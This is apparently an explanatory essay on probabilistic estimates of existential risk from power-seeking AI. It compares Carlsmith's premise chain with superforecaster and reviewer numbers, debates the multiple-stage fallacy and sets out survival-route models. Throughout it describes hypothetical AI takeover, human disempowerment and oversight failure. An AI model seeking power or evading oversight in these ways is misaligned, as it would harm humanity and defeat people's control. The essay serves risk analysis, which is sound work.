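These numbers are much less stable than they look in the table. When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to over 10%, but gave no new probabilities for the premises.

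As a check, Carlsmith also compressed the argument into three premises, with almost the same result:

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

The last of these combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. The short version is easier to understand, but a reader who rejects its 20% estimate would still have to say which of the three premises they doubt.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got an overall estimate of 3%. Shah then decided that one number was too low and raised the estimate to about 4%, as the Alignment Newsletter reported. Shah was a little more hopeful than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with their shared uncertainty.

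### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone. Others then joined them on a shared platform, where they questioned one another's views and could revise their answers until May 2023.

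Carlsmith (2023) published the superforecasters' final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares them with Carlsmith's original estimates. The last column divides Carlsmith's probability by the superforecasters', so a figure above 1 means Carlsmith was more worried about that step.

| Premise | 2021 report | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' product so far | Ratio |
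|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 41.8% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 10.4% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.52% | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.21% | 2.4 |

The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith overall, but more pessimistic about his first three premises. Their lower level of worry therefore did not come from expecting slow progress in AI or thinking it would be easy to align. An automatically generated summary beneath the post mistakenly listed alignment difficulty among the premises they had rated lower, and a reader corrected it.

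Carlsmith and the superforecasters also give similar probabilities for a trillion-dollar disaster. Their estimates for the first four premises multiply to 13.5% and 10.4%, respectively. They disagree more about what would happen next. Carlsmith put the chance that humanity would go on to lose power permanently after such a disaster at 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%.

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters accepted Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment and kept their other five numbers, their product would rise from 0.21% to 1.7%, and the gap would shrink to threefold. Accepting Carlsmith's number for any other single premise would narrow the gap much less.

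Carlsmith regards the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it than on the others. Without that premise, the two products are 5.4% and 0.52%, still about ten times apart.

### Two totals from one group

The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.21%, but when they gave a probability for all six premises together, the median was 1%. This doesn't prove that any of them made a mistake. Each median can come from a different person, and the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Here is a made-up case with three forecasters and two premises:

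| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Gus | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Hal | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

All three multiply correctly. The median of their answers for the two premises together is 9%, but the medians for the separate premises multiply to 1%, because taking the median for each premise removes the high answers.

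Multiplying the premises can also give a higher probability than asking about the whole argument directly. When the superforecasters answered alone in September 2022, their medians for the six premises were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%. These multiply to 0.9%, three times their median of 0.3% for the whole argument.

Some individual answers were inconsistent. One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but they put the overall risk at 15%. Another gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% for the total, although their six probabilities multiply to less than 0.01%. The last three would make more sense if this person had estimated each event's overall probability, without assuming the earlier premises. That would be an easy mistake to make, because it is hard to keep five assumptions in mind while judging a sixth claim.

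The changes between the two rounds are harder to interpret. The medians for the decisive steps fell, from 13.5% to 5% for disempowerment and from 76.5% to 40% for catastrophe, but the median for the whole argument rose from 0.3% to 1%. Because new people had joined, the figures can't show how much anyone changed their mind, or whether they did so for good reasons.

### A different question about the same risk

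Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. Under that assumption, their median estimate was a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct, or have its future potential drastically curtailed, through loss of control of AGI by 2200.

The 6% isn't directly comparable with the 1%, which also covers futures without powerful AI. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070, so their 1% overall corresponds to 1% / 80% = 1.25% if that happens. The 6% is still almost five times as high. Its later deadline allows another 130 years for things to go wrong, and the question covers any loss of control, including routes that skip one of the six premises. The medians don't show how much each difference contributed.

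AGI and APS systems are also different milestones. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ enough to make both numbers possible, but leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, the chance that it arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200 is 40% × 6% = 2.4%. So the same group's answers could support a headline figure of 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% or 6%, depending on the question and the method of calculation.

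### Whether the comparison changed Carlsmith's mind

The superforecasters' lower estimates made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of the original estimate, but Carlsmith did not move heavily towards them. Carlsmith found their written arguments largely unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust their forecasts alone on questions set decades ahead, where they have less of a track record. Carlsmith had also already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk.

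Carlsmith accepts that this last reason has limits. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have been a reason to worry more, lower numbers must be a reason to worry at least somewhat less. How much less depends on how strongly Carlsmith had expected low numbers.

Carlsmith also suspects that the two sides often know the same considerations and disagree mainly about how much weight to give each one. Weights are hard to argue about, and judging them may be what good forecasters do best. Two people can use a chain of premises to find the step where they disagree and still have nothing new to tell each other about it.

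### The invited reviewers

The reviewers Carlsmith invited assigned their own probabilities to the same premises, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. The table lists the ten reviewers whose answers fit the six-premise form, from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. The last column gives the premise on which each reviewer's probability differed from Carlsmith's by the largest ratio.

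| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total | Furthest from Carlsmith on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | difficulty, 400 times lower |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | difficulty, 2.7 times lower |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | timelines, 2.6 times lower |
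| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | timelines, 6.5 times lower |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | failures, 6.5 times lower |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | failures, 1.6 times lower |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | difficulty, 1.8 times higher |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | difficulty, 1.6 times higher |
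| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | disempowerment, 2 times higher |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | disempowerment, 2.4 times higher |

Two reviewers' answers don't fit the table. Soares merged the later steps and gave 85% for timelines, 95% for a premise similar to alignment difficulty and 95% for the catastrophe that would follow, which multiply to 77%. A second anonymous reviewer was almost certain that APS systems would arrive but put the probability of disempowerment far below 1%, which made the total less than 0.001%.

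No single premise explains most of the reviewers' differences, as one does for the superforecasters. Thorstad's tiny total comes mainly from the premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and Thorstad wanted more argument for the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power at all. Garfinkel found it plausible that developers could simply select systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for three of the premises, but expected powerful AI later and thought people could correct failures fairly easily.

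Some reviewers also wanted to change the premises. Soares and Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that splitting the risk into premises can lower estimates. Kokotajlo had a similar worry and gave a total of 65%, although the six probabilities in the table multiply to 44%.

Reviewers repeatedly disagreed about warning shots, which had no premise of their own. The anonymous reviewer in the table gave high-impact failures only 10%, partly because they hoped warning shots would lead people to fix problems early. Kokotajlo gave 90% and saw many ways the world might never get a suitable warning. Soares doubted that people would respond adequately even if they got one, and thought few systems would be powerful enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for people to correct. Nanda suggested giving warning shots a separate step. That would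 have been useful, because whether there will be a warning and whether people will act on it are much clearer questions to argue about than whether 10% or 90% is right for premise four.

### When a premise comes true

Like Ann and Ben, Wallace and the anonymous reviewer reached the same estimate, 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070 but thought failures would probably be severe if developers built hard-to-align systems. The anonymous reviewer thought APS systems would almost certainly arrive but that people would probably prevent the worst failures. If both learned only that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to 2.5%.

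The same calculation works for Carlsmith. Suppose someone who accepts the 2021 probabilities now treats the first premise as certain. Its 65% becomes 100%, which has the same effect as dividing the total by 0.65:

5.1% / 0.65 = 7.9%

If they also become certain of the second premise, they divide by 0.80 as well:

7.9% / 0.80 = 9.9%

Learning only that a premise is true leaves the later numbers alone, because they already assume it. Carlsmith's three-premise version has an example of this. It puts alignment difficulty at 35% instead of 40%, since it doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. The two figures fit together if difficulty has a 15% chance of being true when incentives are weak:

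80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%

Someone who learns that incentives are strong should therefore move from 35% to 40%, and the six-premise chain has already done this for them.

But people who learn that a premise is true always learn other things too. If they see APS systems arrive, they also see when the systems arrive, how developers made them and how they behave. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty covered every possible arrival date up to 2070, and one reason it wasn't higher was that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling AI systems' objectives. If the systems arrive within a few years, researchers will have had much less time.

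Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 40% came from a one-in-three chance of early arrival, with difficulty at 60%, and a two-in-three chance of late arrival, with difficulty at 30%. Someone who learns that APS systems have arrived early should raise the third premise to 60%. With the first premise certain and the other probabilities unchanged, the total is then

100% × 80% × 60% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 11.9%

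instead of 7.9%. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which the later premises could come true. Other details could lower the total. If the new systems had shown no sign of seeking power under long and searching tests, alignment difficulty should fall, and a small early accident that led governments to impose strict rules could reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar one. A person who changes the first number to 100% and stops there has used only part of the news.

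The chain also shows that Carlsmith and the superforecasters would react most differently if APS systems sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. The first four premises would then be true. Carlsmith's remaining numbers would give a 40% × 95% = 38% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' medians would give 5% × 40% = 2%. Some superforecasters might no longer believe their 5% after seeing such a disaster. It would be better for them to find this out beforehand, by imagining the disaster in detail and asking whether they would still believe that number.

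If the first two premises were certain, Carlsmith's original total would rise only to 9.9%, so changes to those premises alone can't explain the 2022 revision to over 10%. Carlsmith must also have raised at least one later premise or the allowance for catastrophes outside the chain. Readers can't tell which, because the note gave only a new overall probability.

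## The dispute over multiplying conditional probabilities

Some critics think that multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does, tends to give a low estimate even if the real risk from AI is high. They accuse people who use this method of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, the alleged error of making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each a middling probability. The name comes from an argument about an American election.

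### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver's article, *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, listed six hurdles and gave Trump about a 50% chance at each:

0.5⁶ = 1.6%

By early 2016 Trump had cleared four of them. If he had a 50% chance of clearing each of the last two, his chance of winning would have been 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74%, and he went on to win.

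Yudkowsky named the fallacy in a Facebook post before the race was decided. Trump's victory doesn't mean the 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky granted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. The 25% estimate looked much worse, and Yudkowsky gave three reasons why such forecasts fail.

The most important is that the later probabilities often aren't truly conditional. Silver was probably imagining the Trump of August 2015 in the later contests, when the calculation called for a Trump who had already won the earlier ones. To see how much this matters, take an invented forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump is a passing fad, with a 40% chance at each hurdle, and a 20% chance that he is a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at each. His chance at the first hurdle is then

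80% × 40% + 20% × 90% = 50%

Fads rarely clear several hurdles, so every success makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate, and his chance at the next hurdle rises:

| Hurdle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing it after clearing all the earlier ones | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% |

These multiply to 11%. If the forecaster wrote down 50% six times, they would get 1.6%, about a seventh of what their own beliefs imply. After four successes, the forecaster should give Trump a 72% chance of clearing the last two, which is close to the market's 74%. The real market had also seen Trump's margins and his rivals' weaknesses, so 74% isn't exactly the number Silver should have had in mind. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

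Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the same result, in which case not every stage on their list has to happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The last diagnosis is that people avoid extreme probabilities. As the table shows, someone who avoids them can make almost any event look unlikely by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

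| Chance at each stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 12 stages | 24 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 75% | 42% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 0.000006% |

If an event with six stages has a 90% chance, the stages need to average about 98%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to set these probabilities too low. To match the market in early 2016, they would have had to give Trump about a 90% chance of clearing one of his remaining hurdles and 80% for the other, and both estimates would have sounded reckless.

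### Kaufman's answer

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the many things that could go wrong along the way.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original estimate explained. For instance, the probability of the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society had not already collapsed. Kaufman also gave a low probability to simulating a frozen person's brain being too expensive, because a future that had reached that stage would almost certainly have cheap, powerful computers. Kaufman saw simulation as the only serious path to revival, and put the chance of reviving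 the body itself below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded a threshold set before the calculation.

Kaufman did admit that the first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, a flaw that a later version fixed. Kaufman also agreed that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after a series of surprises. Nobody can do this for some thirty probabilities without missing something. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival.

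Yudkowsky's post gave only two examples of the method failing, and Kaufman pointed to a field where it works. Online businesses estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the share of visitors who click, the share of those clickers who register, and the share of those registered users who pay. Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the final figure. This is good evidence that splitting a question can help, but a business can get its conditional numbers by counting how many registered users go on to pay. AI forecasters have no such counts, so they have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and estimate the later ones from there.

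### The rule and its inputs

Both sides accept the chain rule. One defender of staged estimates jokes that critics commit their own fallacy by believing that a true equation is false, and complains that people repeat the name "multiple-stage fallacy" without looking for the actual mistake. A critic who has found a mistake should be able to identify an unnecessary stage, or a probability that ignores what the forecaster would have learned from the earlier stages. Unless the critic does so, the forecaster has nothing to correct. Splitting an estimate into stages also doesn't always lower it, as the superforecasters' first answers to Carlsmith's premises showed.

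Some readers told Carlsmith that a 5% risk meant 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, which seemed far too confident to them. Carlsmith replied that people who don't break a claim into parts can fail to notice how many things it assumes. Carlsmith also added a version with three premises, partly to address this worry, and it gave almost the same estimate as the version with six. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the number of stages produced the low estimate, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and knew the first result when choosing the second.

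Carlsmith also considered how much risk the chain of premises might leave out. Nearly any takeover by power-seeking AI would involve high-impact failures and human disempowerment, so those premises would almost certainly be true if a takeover occurred. But a takeover could happen even if the premises about incentives or alignment difficulty were false, for instance if someone released a system that never looked safe. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk, and if he is right, adding them would at most double the 5%.

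A list of alternative routes can exaggerate risk, just as a list of stages can understate it. Suppose someone names twelve mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each 5% because 1% would feel dismissive. The total is 60%, whereas 1% each would give 12%. People seldom write out this sum. More often they say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which suggests high risk but is harder to check than a chain of probabilities because it contains no numbers.

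### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

The dispute resumed in 2026 over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways humanity might escape disaster and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

| Escape | Chance that it works | Risk left |
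|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The Bulldog thought a 2.6% risk was horrifying and higher than a person's risk of dying in a car accident. He also answered the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy in advance. He wrote that his numbers were explicitly conditional, and that people can make the opposite mistake by forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who wins the early stages will probably win the later ones, whereas an AI that turns out misaligned is still far from certain to kill everyone.

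Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the Bulldog had avoided the most obvious errors, but replied that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. The two rows at 70% are the best evidence for this. The first relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers. The second applies only if that has failed, yet the Bulldog's reasons for optimism about it again included using reinforcement learning to direct the AI's drives, so he counted some of the same evidence twice.

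Harms asks why these are separate stages at all. Together they give alignment a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), and the Bulldog might not have given so high a figure if asked for it directly. If he had said 70% for the two combined, his total would have been

90% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 8.6%

which is more than three times as high. If he kept them separate but lowered the second from 70% to 40%, because a world where ordinary training fails is probably one where alignment is hard, the total would be 5.2%.

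Harms also objects to the Bulldog's suggestion of taking "the outside view" on each step, meaning a judgement from general experience instead of the details. As a parody, Harms imagines a chain in which humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 might feel that 99% was a safe guess for that year, and for all the others. The risk of catastrophe would then be

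1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Here the same habit has produced a frighteningly high number.

The five escapes leave out some dangers too. People could deliberately misuse an obedient superintelligence, a risk the Bulldog put at 8% elsewhere in his review. Humanity might gradually lose its influence without any attack, or one rogue system might hold everyone hostage even if most others were aligned.

Harms and the Bulldog did find where they disagreed, but they needed a conversation as well as the list. Harms had been unsure what period the first row covered, and learned that it covered the whole future and included a permanent global ban. The Bulldog accepted some of the criticisms and corrected his review. Harms came to think that their central disagreement was about today's AI models. The Bulldog believes that models such as Claude are already aligned and that the danger is that later ones will go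 wrong. Harms believes that no existing model is aligned, and that they seem friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. None of the five rows covers whether current models are aligned, although the answer affects at least the second, third and fourth.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

Soares and Lifland object to the direction of Carlsmith's chain. It lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while they think it more natural to list what must go right for humanity to survive. In principle the direction can't matter, because the chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%, but in practice it can change the estimate a lot. A forecaster who gives 75% to every serious claim about AI would put the risk at 18% if asked about six steps to catastrophe, but at 82% if asked about six things that must all go right, since the 18% would then be the chance of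 survival.

Lifland compares the problem to a board game, in which good players aim for a position from which they can hardly lose. For AI this would be a world where nobody is ever likely to release a dangerous power-seeking system. Carlsmith's premises, Lifland thinks, encourage readers to picture one system and ask whether it would take over, and to forget how many developers there might be. Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping control of their AI, and their chances are independent. All ten succeed with a probability of only

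0.95¹⁰ = 60%

so there is a 40% chance that at least one fails. If a safe position is hard to reach, very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises may be correct, even though they feel overconfident. Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI, by whatever route, at 35–40%.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of a good future depends on many things outside the argument, such as human misuse of obedient AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, and that the argument could have stressed this more. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That seems right, and the question would be more useful to both of them than whether a chain of probabilities should start from doom or from survival.

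### Four routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they think that one success would be enough. They describe four routes by which humanity might survive the next few thousand years:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Against this, AI may speed up its own improvement, and millions of systems with merely human abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.
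- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. Governments would have to agree about the danger and then resist racing one another. A serious accident might persuade them.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. It wouldn't have to be kind, only indifferent. Even an indifferent AI might compete with people for resources, though, and if it simply left them alone, companies would go on to build others that they could put to work.
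- *Oversight.* Some powerful AI systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. They would have to do this almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four routes to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI that held political power but left people free in their private lives wouldn't count.

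Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for several imaginary people by multiplying the probabilities of the four failures, each conditional on the earlier ones. The middle columns show the chance that each route succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
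| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because only a very confident person can get below that. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to get below 5%, since 20% × 25% = 5%.

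Two of the paper's other figures need correcting. It puts the risk for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each route to survival a 5% to 25% chance, between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴ = 32%. It also states that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of the risk of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a threefold difference.

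If the argument starts from survival, a sceptic has to say which route to survival will work and why, and can no longer just call stories of doom speculative. Multiplying the probabilities still tends to produce a low risk, because destruction requires all four routes to fail. A person who cautiously gives each failure a 50% chance gets a risk of 6%. Soares and Lifland could reply by accepting the four routes but giving each a small chance of working, since each requires many things to go right. A ban, for instance, would require leaders to recognise the danger, judge it greater than the benefits of AI, agree with their rivals, and keep the agreement for thousands of years.

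### When the failures share a cause

Cappelen and colleagues note that survival depends on whether the holes in the slices are independent, and that some of their objections to alignment also apply to oversight. An AI in conflict with humanity over resources, for example, would be harder both to align and to control. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of failing when considered by itself. If the failures are independent, the risk is 6.25%. If a failure of alignment raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 80%, it becomes

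50% × 50% × 50% × 80% = 10%

Now suppose that all four depend on something nobody knows yet, such as how wisely humanity handles new technology. In half of all possible worlds every route has an 80% chance of failing, and in the other half 20%. Each still fails half the time overall, but the risk is

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

The same calculation applied to Trump, whose early wins were evidence that he was a strong candidate. Here, each failed route is evidence that the world is one of the dangerous ones. Truly conditional probabilities already account for this. They would be 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which multiply to the same 20.6%. Someone who considers each route separately may wrongly write 50% four times.

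If the four routes always failed together, the risk would be 50%. But one route's failure can also make another's less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety technology stops it, so nobody sees a reason to ban further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If the technology had failed, the shock might have led to a ban. In cases like this, the risk could be below 6.25%, and it would be zero if at least one route always succeeded. So a 50% chance of failure for each route taken separately is compatible with any overall risk from zero to 50%.

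### Upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that a list of steps to catastrophe tends to leave out other ways for things to go wrong, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, while a list of routes to survival tends to leave out other ways to survive, so it gives an upper bound. Dung's example of a missing route to survival is a world where many powerful AI systems have goals that conflict with ours but keep one another in check, much as no single person has ever been able to conquer all of humanity. Adding a route called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

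Dung recommends making both estimates. The true probability should lie between them, and if the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one must be wrong. This is a useful check, but the bounds hold only if their inputs are right. If a forecaster overestimates the chance that each route works, their supposed upper bound could be far too low. The two estimates must also describe the same outcome over the same period, so Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the moderate optimist's 6.25% over thousands of years can't be the lower and upper ends of one range.

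In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk and are happy to add Dung's world of many AI systems as a fifth route to survival. If that route had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, it would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%. They doubt that they have missed much else. They compare the task to listing the usual reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a better party, and argue that it would be strange if the real reason weren't on the list. But people can list those reasons because they have seen many friends skip parties, and they have no similar experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

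### A distribution for every step

All these chains use one number for each step, even when the person giving it is very unsure. In 2022 a health economist argued that accounting for this uncertainty lowers the best estimate of the risk to 1.6%. The argument was an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had put the risk at about 15% if AGI was built.

The economist asked 42 people, mostly readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic, for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps that left out whether AGI would arrive. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. The economist then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each question, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. This sampling method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric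 Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity sees no signs of alien civilisations.

A two-step chain shows why low results are so common. Suppose the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. The table shows the nine possible products.

| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| **First step 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
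| **First step 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The mean is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. But five of the nine products are 9% or less, so the median, the middle value, is only 9%. A low number reduces the product by a larger factor than a high one increases it. Going from 50% to 10% divides the product by five, while going from 50% to 90% doesn't even double it. The relative gap between mean and median grows as the chain gets longer, and with six steps the mean would be almost eight times the median.

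The method assumes that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated. If one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%, their totals are 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the results mix the two forecasters' answers and represent neither one's view. Real forecasters show a milder version of this pattern. Carlsmith's reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high ones for others, in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the mean risk was about 17%, compared with 9.6% when the computer shuffled them.

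The 1.6% is a third kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. The economist used a computer to approximate it, converting each result into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back into a probability. This average gives very small probabilities a lot of weight. The choice of average mattered for the contest because the Future Fund had said an estimate below 3% would change its plans. The 1.6% was below that threshold, unlike the 9.6%.

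Critics replied that anyone deciding what to do should use the ordinary mean. If there were 900 worlds, 100 for each of the nine products in the table, a catastrophe would happen in one of the first hundred, five of the next, and so on, for a total of 225, or 25%. An insurer that set its prices by the median of 9% would soon go bankrupt. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 1% or 49% should act as though it were 25% until they learn more.

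The economist only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the spread of the results than about how to average them. If humanity may live in either a fairly safe world or a very dangerous one, finding out which is valuable. The answers suggested that the best question to study was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. This is a good reason to look at the whole distribution, and it is compatible with using the mean until more is known. But the spread measures disagreement among 42 people, so it does not show that half of all possible worlds are safe.

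## Public trees and checklists for building one's own estimate

Anyone who rejects Carlsmith's numbers can redo the multiplication with their own. Several public tools now do the arithmetic, and some also compare the result with another person's. In May 2026, a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, published one such tool, an interactive scenario tree.

### The four splits of the 2026 tree

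The user first picks a danger, such as an existential catastrophe or the death of everyone, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree then splits the future up to four times:

1. *Does AI make the danger greater?* If it doesn't, the remaining risk comes from things like nuclear war and natural pandemics.
2. *Does most of the danger come from one AI system or from several?* Several systems might fight one another or combine against people, or countries might panic about each other's AI.
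3. *If it comes from one system, does that system have an internal model of the catastrophe?* A simple missile-warning system that a nuclear power trusted to retaliate would have none.
4. *If it has a model, does it expect the catastrophe?* One system might accept human extinction as a cost of reaching its goals. Another might know what a catastrophe is but fail to foresee that its own plan leads to one.

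This gives five kinds of future. The user states how likely each is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it, and the tool multiplies the two and adds up the results. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind of future | Chance of it | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't add to the danger | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Several AI systems | 60% × 50% = 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
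| One system, no internal model | 60% × 50% × 20% = 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| One system, expects catastrophe | 60% × 50% × 80% × 25% = 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| One system, has a model but doesn't expect catastrophe | 60% × 50% × 80% × 75% = 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **8.9%** |

Adding is legitimate because no two of these futures can both happen. (The team also calls the branches independent, which can't be right, since one branch coming true rules out the others.)

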